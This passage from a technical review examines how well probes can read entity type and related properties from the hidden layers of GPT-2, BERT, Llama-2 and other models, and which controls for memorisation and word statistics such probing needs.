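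The closest work to a linear counterpart of EMBER covers only one layer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a logistic regression on the last layer of GPT-2 small to predict OntoNotes entity types. It classified 87.81% of names correctly, compared with 15.91% for always guessing the most common type and 29.81% for the same probe on a GPT-2 with random weights. Unlike a plain linear probe, it also learns how much weight to give each token in a multi-token name.

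They also trained a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units on a learned mixture of layers 1 to 12. It reached 88.43%, only 0.6 points more. If the middle layers held a lot of type information that was no longer readable at the end, this probe should have done much better. This is the best evidence that types stay linearly readable up to GPT-2 small's last layer, but it isn't conclusive because both probes went through the training data only once. EMBER's typing probe trained for 25 passes and reached 92.03% on OntoNotes, so more training might have raised both scores considerably.

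In a third method, Li and colleagues trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to put before the text, then had GPT-2 itself predict the type, with 93.81% accuracy. Because the input repeats the name after the sentence, GPT-2 processes the whole sentence before it predicts the type. A probe at the name's original position has no access to the words that follow, which may explain part of the six-point lead over the linear probe.

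The same paper compares how deep in the model GPT-2 handles five linguistic properties. It summarises each one by a "center of gravity", the average layer number under a set of weights *n* that sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_n[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} n(\ell)\cdot \ell$$

For the nonlinear probe, the weights are those of the learned mixture. For the other two methods, Li and colleagues removed the 48 least useful of the 144 attention heads and counted the remaining heads in each layer. Entity type was the second deepest property with the nonlinear probe and with prompting, and the deepest with the linear probe. The rankings of the other properties varied much more between methods. Parts of speech, for example, were the shallowest with the nonlinear probe and the deepest with prompting.

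Entity type is a relatively late property by all three methods. But a plateau and a peak can have the same center of gravity. Equal weights on all twelve layers give 6.5, and so does a narrow peak between layers 6 and 7.

### GPT-2 curves for other labels

Researchers have trained linear probes at every layer of GPT-2 for properties other than entity type. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether grammatical sentences can be told from ungrammatical ones using GPT-2 XL's hidden states. They used 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", for each of 67 grammatical tasks. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden state of each sentence's last token. They then set aside 26 tasks that a probe on static embeddings could solve with an F1 above 0.9.

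On the remaining 41 tasks, scores rose gradually through the first third of the layers and then declined slightly. He and colleagues treated a curve as level from the first layer that reached 99% of its maximum score. On average, this was about layer 14 of 48 for syntax, 16 for word forms, and 20 for phenomena that involve both meaning and syntax. This measure is more stable than the best-scoring layer because it marks where the plateau begins.

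The WordNet results are closer to entity types in subject but provide less information about depth. WordNet is a hand-made graph of about 117,000 concepts, in which a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) trained a probe to predict whether one concept is a kind of another from the vectors of two words in context. No concept appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe had a hidden layer of 384 units because linear methods had failed to recover WordNet's structure.

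The best layer was 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small, with an F1 of 0.792, and 13 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, with 0.803. GloVe, a set of static embeddings, scored 0.788. GPT-2 small's advantage over GloVe is less than half the reported uncertainty of about 0.01, so even its best layer is not clearly better than GloVe. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude from their layer plot that GPT-2 uses all its layers to encode this kind of meaning. They kept only the first token of each word, which put GPT-2 at a disadvantage because it has not yet processed the rest of the word at that point.

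Accuracy follows a different pattern for a third label, task identity. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, wrote artificial prompts for sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions, averaged the hidden states over each prompt, and trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell the three tasks apart. In GPT-2 small, accuracy rose steadily with depth. In GPT-2 medium, most of the gain came in the second half of the layers, and accuracy approached 90% in the final layers.

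Taken at face value, these curves have no early plateau at all. I would not put much weight on them, though.

These results come from a small set of artificial prompts, and the reported numbers don't fit together well. In a separate test of the last layer, GPT-2 medium reached only 73%, GPT-2 small 60%, and DistilGPT-2, a compressed version, 67%. Raja and Vats describe this as a consistent improvement with size, but DistilGPT-2 is smaller than GPT-2 small and scored higher. They also report that DistilGPT-2 peaks in its middle layers, around layers 5 and 6, but the model has only six layers.

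Task identity is also a property of the whole prompt, while entity type is a property of a few tokens within it, so there is no strong reason to expect the two to follow the same curve.

### A rise and a plateau

The relative depths of the best layers for entity type and WordNet concepts, and of the layers where grammaticality reaches 99% of its maximum, are spread widely:

| Label | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
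|---|---|---|
| Entity type, CoNLL-2003 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Entity type, OntoNotes 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| WordNet concepts | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Grammaticality | not tested | 0.29–0.42 |

Some of this spread must come from differences in probes and measures. But the two rows for entity type use the same method, and the best layer in GPT-2 small still differs between them by a third of the model's depth.

The evidence for the early rise is stronger. The rise appears on both datasets in EMBER's curve for GPT-2 XL, even with a probe that should make the early layers look better, and He and colleagues found a similar rise for grammaticality with a linear probe. The trend after the rise is less certain. The small gap between Li and colleagues' last-layer probe and their mixture of all layers suggests a plateau in GPT-2 small, while the grammaticality curves decline slightly.

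The evidence indicates that entity-type accuracy in GPT-2 rises clearly over the early layers and then stays fairly flat, with a peak whose location depends on the dataset and model size. The evidence that the early layers are worse than the rest is much stronger than the evidence that the middle layers are best.

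## The same curve in other models and for other properties

The belief that different layers of a language model hold different kinds of information comes largely from work on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. It has no causal mask, so its hidden state for a name can draw on words both before and after the name. The two standard sizes are BERT-base, with 12 layers, and BERT-large, with 24.

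### The order of tasks in BERT

Older software for analysing text often worked as a pipeline. One program identified parts of speech, the next used them to parse the sentence, and later ones labelled names and worked out who did what to whom. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow a similar sequence. They trained probes for eight tasks, including entity typing with OntoNotes labels.

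*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* concludes that BERT follows the classical order, which the abstract gives as parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and then coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). Named entities are third of five, but this ranking doesn't by itself place entity types in BERT's middle layers. All five tasks could come in the first half of the network and still have this order.

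The order rests on two summary numbers. For the centre of gravity, the average layer number that Li, Cotterell and Sachan later computed for GPT-2 small, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights *s* along with everything else:

$$\bar{h}_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a), \qquad E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

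Here γ is a learned scale, *a* holds one learned number per layer, and *L* is the number of layers.

The expected layer requires a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on until the last receives all of them. If *S* is the F1 score of the probe that has access to layers 0 to ℓ, then

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = S^{(\ell)} - S^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

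Each Δ is the improvement from adding one more layer. A little algebra gives a form that is easier to interpret:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \big(S^{(L)} - S^{(\ell)}\big)}{S^{(L)} - S^{(0)}}$$

Each term in the numerator is the number of points by which the score still falls short of its final level after a given layer, so layers after the score reaches that level add nothing. The expected layer therefore shows where the curve rises but doesn't identify the best layer on a plateau.

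Suppose a 12-layer model has an F1 of 70 at layer 0, 84 at layer 1, 88 at layer 2, and 90 from layer 3 onwards. Its expected layer is (14 + 8 + 6) / 20 = 1.4. If the mixture in the last probe weights all 13 layers equally, its centre of gravity is 6. For the same model and labels, the expected layer is therefore near the bottom of the network, while the centre of gravity is exactly in the middle.

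### Individual names in BERT

Tenney and colleagues also followed the probes' predictions for single sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the entity probe's top prediction changed from the city to the organisation (the team) between layers 3 and 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, around when the part of speech changed from common noun to proper noun. The semantic role changed later, in layers 6 to 9.

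The second sentence fits the pipeline well, but the first does not. Its semantic-role prediction for "toronto" stabilized by layer 2 or 3, before the entity-type prediction did. Tenney and colleagues describe the order as a general tendency that individual predictions don't always follow.

The Toronto example also shows why results from BERT don't carry over directly to GPT-2. The clearest clues to the sporting sense, "playoffs" and "hits", come after the name. At "toronto", GPT-2 has only "he smoked" as context, so it could not make this revision at that token no matter how many layers it had.

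### The dispute over the BERT order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the ordering statistically and called the evidence "at best, inconclusive". How closely the tasks follow the pipeline order depends on which summary is used. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer has a correlation of 0.933 with the pipeline order, but the centre of gravity has a correlation of only 0.319, which could easily be chance with so few tasks (*p* = 0.44).

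They also object to the expected layer, arguing that layer numbers only give an order, so it is a fallacy to multiply improvements by them. This seems too strict, since an average layer number does at least count blocks. But they are right to compare the expected layer to a torque, which is a real weakness because an improvement counts for more the higher the layer where it occurs. In the invented model above, one extra point at layer 12, which could be noise, would raise the expected layer from 1.4 to 1.9.

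Niu and colleagues' findings about the improvements Δ are more relevant to entity types. The largest improvement came within the first four of BERT-large's 24 layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The tasks differ mainly in how the smaller, later improvements are spread across the layers.

To measure this spread without multiplying by layer numbers, they ranked each task's 24 improvements by size and computed how well the ranking follows depth (Kendall's τ). A value of 1 would mean that every layer helps less than the one before it, and a value near 0 that large and small improvements occur at all depths. Parts of speech scored 0.659, grammatical dependencies 0.493, entity types 0.377 and semantic roles 0.333, which matches the published order. Coreference scored 0.428, which makes it shallower than entity types, although the pipeline puts it last.

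Some probes also did worse when given an extra layer. This would not happen if the score measured only the information available, because each probe receives everything the previous one did. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the added features act as distractors and cause overfitting. Niu and colleagues reply that, in that case, the score mixes what BERT encodes with how well the probe generalises, and that the two are hard to separate. The same problem affects an ordinary layer sweep, even though each probe there receives only one layer.

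Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns how much to rely on each layer and token for each sentence. They trained it on BERT-base with 20 random seeds for each of ten tasks, none of them entity typing. For tasks about surface features, such as sentence length, the probe relied on lower layers. Grammatical and semantic tasks were almost indistinguishable by depth, with a correlation of 0.134 between their layers and the expected order.

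The layer that GridLoc relied on most also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. On the task of detecting swapped words, changing the random seed reduced the standard deviation from 2.2 to 0.8. The choice of token was much steadier, and on nine of the ten tasks the probe usually relied on the same token at every layer. This supports keeping the token fixed in a layer sweep.

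The exception was a task about the depth of a sentence's parse tree, where GridLoc relied on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3. By analogy, a pooled curve for entity type could hide different curves for persons and organisations.

Niu and colleagues suggest that BERT may hold surface, grammatical and semantic information throughout its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. This is close to what we would expect from a residual stream, where information persists once a block has added it.

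Part of the BERT result also holds for other versions of the model. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT on four tasks and found roughly the same order in both. But the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model than in the models trained on one language, and a closer look at parts of speech did not support a neat sequence. If the best depth varies this much between closely related models, a relative depth from BERT is weak evidence about GPT-2.

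### Twenty-five models, in two versions of one paper

Li and Subramani's study of 25 models, from BERT-base to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, has two versions with quite different contents, and people may cite either for claims about entities.

The October 2025 version, *Echoes of BERT* (2025), covers eight tasks, including named entity recognition. This is the version that assigns entity-level information to the middle layers. It uses the expected layer and the centre of gravity, which can both fall in the middle of a network even when no middle layer scores better than the last.

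The 2026 ACL conference version, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covers only word identity (the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection, in six languages, so it can't support a claim about entity types.

Li and Subramani found that linear probes could read inflection throughout the network, while word identity was prominent in early layers and weakened with depth. They suggest that the models trade some detail about the exact word for compact representations that help with prediction.

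Inflection, like entity type, sorts a very large number of words into a few classes. Word identity is closer to which person or place a name refers to. The comparison suggests that a model's hidden states can lose information about the exact item while its class stays easy to read. It is only an analogy, though, because an English ending such as "-ed" often reveals the inflection directly, and few names have a comparable marker of entity type.

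### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2 and Pythia models and saved the hidden state of the last token of each name at every layer. They then trained linear probes on these states to predict either latitude and longitude or a date. The date was the year of death for historical figures and the year of release for songs, films and books.

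Since these labels are numbers, the probes used ridge regression in place of logistic regression. With one hidden state per row of *A* and the true coordinates or dates in *Y*, the probe finds the weights *W* that minimise

$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the result with *R*², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives about 0.

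For both places and dates, *R*² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then reached a plateau. Larger models scored higher, but the pattern was fairly consistent across models and datasets. At a relative depth of 0.6, the scores for Llama-2 were:

| Names | Number | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
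| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, did barely better than the linear probe and sometimes did worse. By this depth, the information was in a form that a linear probe could use. The low scores for New York City probably reflect how obscure many of its schools and bridges are.

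Context can't explain much of the rise. Many of the inputs were bare names, and adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference to the 70B model's scores. The tokens of a place name don't usually show where the place is either, so the model has to supply the location from what it learned in training. This seems to take about half of its layers.

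Entity type may behave the same way for names that give no hint of their type. GPT-2's early layers could use the word "County" in "Riverside County", but for "Ekeus" the model would need helpful context or stored information about the name. A type curve averages over both kinds of name, so it could rise steeply at first and then more slowly.

A probe could reach a high *R*² even if the models don't store coordinates as such, by reading which country a place is in and learning for itself where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training set. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions lay closer to its true position than its own predicted position did. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the 70B model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe usually put the missing countries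 in the right direction but at the wrong position, so it had memorised part of the map. The scores also don't show how much of the information static embeddings would have supplied.

In the same experiments, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the hidden states to their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first several components separated the types of entity in each dataset. These types, such as cities and natural landmarks, were finer than those of CoNLL-2003, but the result still suggests that type is one of the most prominent differences between the hidden states of names in Llama-2.

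### Which entity a name refers to

A model can also encode which particular entity a name refers to. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studied this in GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its difficult cases include ambiguous names, such as "Oxford" for the city or the university, and different names for one entity, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

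They fed each sentence to the model twice in a row and took the hidden state of the name's last token in the second copy. Despite the causal mask, that state can draw on the words that follow the name, because they already appeared in the first copy. The curve therefore doesn't describe how GPT-2 processes a sentence it is given only once.

They then used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate labelled groups, to reduce each hidden state to 20 numbers. In this smaller space, they measured whether each entity's vectors lie close together and apart from other entities' vectors. Their F1 score combines purity, the share of vectors near an entity's centre that belong to that entity, with inverse purity, the share of the entity's vectors that lie near that centre. They also trained a linear probe to name the entity.

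All of these scores peaked at a relative depth of about 0.2, or layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in Llama-2 7B. The linear probe reached an F1 of around 0.9. Sakata and colleagues also averaged Llama-2 7B's clustering F1 across difficulty levels. For ambiguous names, this average rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at layer 0 but had separated by layer 8. For entities with several names, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.81 and was lower again at layers 16 and 32.

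Later layers might still identify entities, but in a way that needs more than the 20 dimensions kept after reduction. At Llama-2 7B's best layer, the F1 was 0.90 with 20 dimensions, only 3% below its value with all 4,096. The loss could be larger at layers where the information is less compact.

Early layers also did best in a different kind of test. Sakata and colleagues gave Llama-2 13B a question of the form "Does X refer to A or B?" and replaced the vector at X with a hidden state for one of two candidates, such as San Diego and San Francisco. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time with hidden states from early layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Layer 4 of 40 gave the best results.

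Gurnee and Tegmark report that their scores for place and time rise through the first half of the model and then plateau. Sakata and colleagues describe those scores as peaking in early layers and say that this matches their own early peak, but the two results differ. The difference makes sense if a model first works out which entity a name refers to and then adds facts about it.

### Why identity and type can peak at different depths

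A linear probe may not be able to read type everywhere it can read identity. Once we know that a name refers to Paris, we also know that it refers to a city, because we know facts about Paris. A linear probe has no such facts and can only draw flat boundaries between groups of vectors, and the members of one type may not lie on the same side of any such boundary.

Suppose that an early layer represents four names with two numbers each:

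| Name | Type | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | location | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| London | location | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Nike | organisation | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Shell | organisation | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |

The early vectors are the corners of a square, with the two cities at opposite corners. A linear probe can identify all four names, because a straight line can separate any corner from the other three. But no straight line separates the cities from the companies. If a later block adds the third number, a probe can read the type from that number alone. A linear probe can then read identity at both layers, but type only at the later one.

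With 768 dimensions and only four names, a probe could separate the names into any set of types. The example becomes realistic with thousands of names, or with a name-disjoint split, where the probe is tested on names it hasn't seen. An identity probe can't be tested in the same way, because it must see each entity in training to have a label for it. It can therefore benefit from recognising a familiar string of tokens. Early layers should be well suited to this once attention has combined the pieces of a name, because they have changed the token embeddings least.

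In later layers, identity is also easier to damage. If the vectors for different cities lie 1 unit apart and those for cities and companies lie 10 units apart, a disturbance of 1 unit can move the vector for Paris to that for London, but it will still be among the cities. The same change in the hidden states would therefore lower the identity curve but barely affect the type curve. Sakata and colleagues note that overlap within a broad category may even be useful, for example if a model treats painters and musicians alike as artists.

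These results don't prove that GPT-2 identifies an entity first and its type later. For a rare name in a helpful sentence, the type could come first. In "U.N. official Ekeus", the word "official" indicates a person even if GPT-2 learned nothing about Ekeus in training. A direct test would involve training both kinds of probe on the same names and hidden states, whereas the results so far come from different models, datasets and measures.

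Despite those differences, none of the published curves shows a clear peak in the middle third followed by a fall. Only word identity and entity identity clearly favour particular layers, and both favour early ones.

| Property | Model | Shape of the curve | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity type | GPT-2 XL, nonlinear probe | lower in early layers, no reported trend after that | 0.63–0.75 |
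| Entity type | BERT-large, cumulative probes | largest improvement within the first four layers, smaller ones later | not applicable |
| Word identity | 25 models, including GPT-2 | high in early layers, then falling | early layers |
| Inflection | 25 models, including GPT-2 | readable throughout | no clear best layer |
| Place and time | Llama-2 and Pythia | smooth rise, then a plateau | from about 0.5 onwards |
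| Entity identity | GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral | early peak, with a later decline in Llama-2 7B | about 0.2 |

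## Controls for memorised names, word statistics and chance

If a linear probe on layer 6 of GPT-2 small assigns the right type to 93% of test names, GPT-2 may have worked out the types from the names and their contexts. But the probe may also have memorised names from its training set or used word statistics already in the embeddings, and layer 6 may have scored higher than nearby layers by chance. Some of these problems raise the score about equally at every layer, which doesn't affect a claim about middle layers. Others favour particular layers, and can create or hide the pattern the sweep is meant to measure.

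### Names that occur in both training and test data

If "Baghdad" is in the training set as a location, a probe can get it right in the test set by recognising the word. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how often this is possible in 17 datasets that researchers use for probing. On OntoNotes, a simple lookup table of training examples would type 70.5% of the test examples correctly. (The figure for CoNLL-2003 is 86.9%, but it seems to count every word in the text, including those outside names.)

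They then removed these examples from the test data and compared linear probes on the top layer of BERT with the same probes on a BERT with random weights. On OntoNotes, the accuracies were as follows, with the first column calculated from the relative drops that they report:

| | All test examples | Without memorisable examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT | 92.9% | 88.0% |
| BERT with random weights | 50.7% | 35.8% |

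The trained model lost 5 points and the random one lost 15. Repeated names therefore help most when the hidden states contain little other information about type. In GPT-2, this should be true at layer 0 and perhaps in the first few blocks. Repetition would then make the curve start too high and the early rise look too small. A name-disjoint split should lower the whole curve, especially at the earliest layers. These predictions for GPT-2 are extrapolated from BERT's top layer.

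A probe that uses the last token of each name can still rely on memorisation, even if no full name occurs in both the training and test data. For example, the last tokens of "John Smith" and "Mary Smith" have the same vector at layer 0, apart from the position embedding. A stricter split also puts all names with the same last word in the same set.

The stricter split has a drawback: it stops the probe from learning that "County" usually ends the name of a location, which is a real regularity of English. I think both splits are worth running. The difference between the two curves shows how much the probe relies on familiar endings at each layer, and we expect this difference to shrink with depth.

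### Names that GPT-2 has already read

A name-disjoint split controls what the probe has seen, but GPT-2 may have read the name thousands of times during its own training. Epure and Hennequin (2022), in *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, tested how much this matters in a medium-sized GPT-2. They used no probe. For each name, they wrote competing statements such as "Cinderella is a city" and "Cinderella is a character", and chose the type whose statement had the lowest perplexity:

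$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here the *s* are the *n* tokens of the statement, and a low value means that GPT-2 finds the statement likely.

They had no access to GPT-2's training data, so they estimated its exposure to a name from its own predictions. One measure concerns the words. If a word consists of several tokens, the measure takes the probability that GPT-2 gives to the last token after the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities over the name. The other measure concerns the transitions between words, such as how strongly GPT-2 expects "Britain" after "Great". They then compared names with high and low exposure:

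| Names | Measure of exposure | F1, high exposure | F1, low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, persons | words | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| CoNLL-2003, locations | words | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| CoNLL-2003, organisations | words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| DBpedia, average of four types | words | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| DBpedia, average of four types | transitions | 0.77 | 0.70 |

DBpedia is built from Wikipedia, which GPT-2's training data left out. Epure and Hennequin conclude that GPT-2's exposure to the words in a name matters more than its exposure to the exact name. The result for locations is uncertain because only 80 of them had low exposure. The word measure also counts any single-token word as having full exposure, so names with low exposure tend to contain words that the tokeniser splits into pieces. This splitting could account for part of the difference.

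These results come from GPT-2's output, so they don't show at which layer exposure starts to matter. A layer sweep with separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar names could show this. If the later part of the rise comes from facts that GPT-2 has stored about a name, the curve for unfamiliar names should level off earlier and lower.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests a way to isolate context. Epure and Hennequin gave GPT-2 sixteen worked examples, then had it find names of a given type in tweets. Averaged over six types, F1 was 0.61 with the original names, 0.73 with famous names in their place, and 0.57 with random strings such as "xgwqicng". They take this as evidence that GPT-2 relies more on the name than on its context. GPT-2 still did surprisingly well with the random strings, but these stand out in a sentence, so they are easy to find even without knowing their type.

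In a layer sweep, the researcher supplies the boundaries of each name, so a name gains no advantage from standing out in the text. If the researcher assigns the strings used as names to the four types at random, any accuracy above 25% must come from the surrounding text. Accuracy at layer 0 should be 25% as long as names of each type appear at matching positions, and the accuracy curve across layers then shows only how information from the context reaches the name.

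### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise. In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The labels have no connection with meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

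$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

For entity types, the control labels could make "Baghdad" a person and "Ekeus" an organisation in every sentence. Take an invented test set in which 60% of the mentions have names that also occur in training. A probe with perfect memory gets all of these right and guesses the other 40%, so the highest accuracy it can expect on the control task is

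$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

Three invented probes might score as follows:

| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, linear | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| Layer 8, linear | 93% | 43% | 50 points |
| Layer 8, nonlinear | 94% | 66% | 28 points |

At layer 8, the nonlinear probe gains one point on the real task and 23 on the control task. Its small advantage could therefore come from memorising names.

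Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast for parts of speech, with 45 possible labels, in ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks instead of transformer blocks. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6%, while the real-task score was still 97.2%. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did little. EMBER's hidden layer of 4,096 units is larger than any of these, so its selectivity may well be low.

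Control tasks don't combine easily with name-disjoint splits. If no test name occurs in training, the probe cannot predict the random labels of the test names. Its expected control accuracy is 25% at every layer, so selectivity is just accuracy minus 25 points. The researcher can run the control task on a separate split with repeated names, or attach the random labels to something that repeats, such as the last word of the name.

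*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for the position of hidden states in models' step-by-step reasoning. A state's position partly predicts its label, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Similarly, shuffling entity types among names with the same last word would show whether a probe can do more than recognise those words.

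Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes rely more on word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

However, a difference in selectivity doesn't prove that one layer represents the property better, because control accuracy also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the hidden states. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li and colleagues ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 small. The same logistic regression probe scored 48.75% when the model had its trained weights and 35.76% when its weights were random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless treats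 high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property.

In a layer sweep, selectivity is therefore the type curve minus something close to a word-identity curve. Li and Subramani found that word identity gets harder to read with depth in many models, so selectivity could rise towards the later layers even if type were equally readable throughout. This makes selectivity better for choosing a probe than for ranking layers. Once the probe is fixed, accuracy on a name-disjoint split gives a clearer comparison between layers.

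### A GPT-2 with random weights

A probe may get some of its accuracy without a trained language model. In a GPT-2 with random weights, each token still has its own vector, and attention still mixes in vectors from earlier tokens. The probe can use these vectors to recognise names from its training set.

This explains why Li and colleagues' linear probe did better than guessing even on a random GPT-2 small. Their nonlinear probe scored 35.87% on the random model, 6 points more than the linear one, but was only 0.6 points ahead on the trained model. This suggests that the extra capacity mostly helps the probe learn the task on its own, although the two probes also used different layers.

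The linear probe scored 58 points higher on the trained model than on the random-weight one, so GPT-2's score is mostly due to training. This comparison doesn't show how training affects the way the score changes across layers, because it did not test the layers one by one. A layer-by-layer sweep needs a random-weight score at every layer, ideally averaged over several initialisations.

A second version of this control keeps GPT-2's trained embeddings and resets only the blocks to random weights. Hewitt and Liang similarly tested an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. It scored 96.3% on parts of speech, almost as much as ELMo's trained second layer. In GPT-2, random blocks can mix a little of "New" into the vector for "York" without having learned about cities. If accuracy also rises over the first random blocks, mixing alone may explain that part of the early rise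 in the trained model's curve.

### Layer 0 and static embeddings

Trained static embeddings already contain a good deal of information about words because they summarise which other words each word tends to occur with. Cities, for example, occur near different words than companies do. Sources of static embeddings include layer 0 of GPT-2, as well as GloVe and Word2Vec, which were trained separately and on different text.

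Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's results these word statistics could explain. Gurnee and Tegmark had read places and dates from the hidden states of Llama-2 and Pythia. Barenholtz used their worldwide places and historical figures, with the same training and test sets. A linear probe predicted each name's coordinates or year of death from the average of its words' static vectors. Across three sets of word vectors, *R*² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death.

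An average of word vectors can't tell which Georgia a text refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. On the names that have such a vector, the results were:

| Vectors | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error | *R*², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
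| Wikipedia2Vec, one per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The transformers still add something, because they have to identify the entity from its name, whereas the researcher gives Wikipedia2Vec the right article. Llama-2 also locates places much more precisely and orders places within a country somewhat better. But most of its advantage over word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

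Entity type is also a coarse grouping. If word statistics can often sort places into countries, they can probably tell cities from companies even more reliably. We should therefore expect a high static baseline for entity types, which leaves less room for GPT-2's blocks to improve on it. Barenholtz did not test entity types or GPT-2, so this still needs to be measured directly.

There is some evidence that GPT-2 can do worse than a static baseline. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities. Compared with probes trained on shuffled coordinates, the error was 50% lower for Word2Vec but only 36% lower for GPT-2. However, they averaged GPT-2's last four layers, so an earlier layer might have done better. In the WordNet study by Aspillaga and colleagues, GloVe came close to GPT-2 small.

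A static baseline is a horizontal line on the plot, so it does not change the shape of the curve, but it shows how much of the height could come from word statistics. Layer 0 needs more care because the last token of a name contains only the end of the name at that layer. Barenholtz tested Llama-2-7B and found an *R*² for year of death of 0.31 at the last token of layer 0, 0.52 with the layer 0 vectors averaged over the whole name, and 0.78 at the selected layer. Including the other tokens was therefore enough to produce almost half of the rise from 0.31 to 0.78. For latitude, the three values were 0.49, 0.53 and 0.88, so the other tokens explained much less of the rise.

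Plotting the averaged layer 0 score next to the ordinary one is useful. If GPT-2's type score rises from 75% to 93% across the layers and the averaged embeddings score 85%, ten of the 18 points gained might reflect only the rest of the name.

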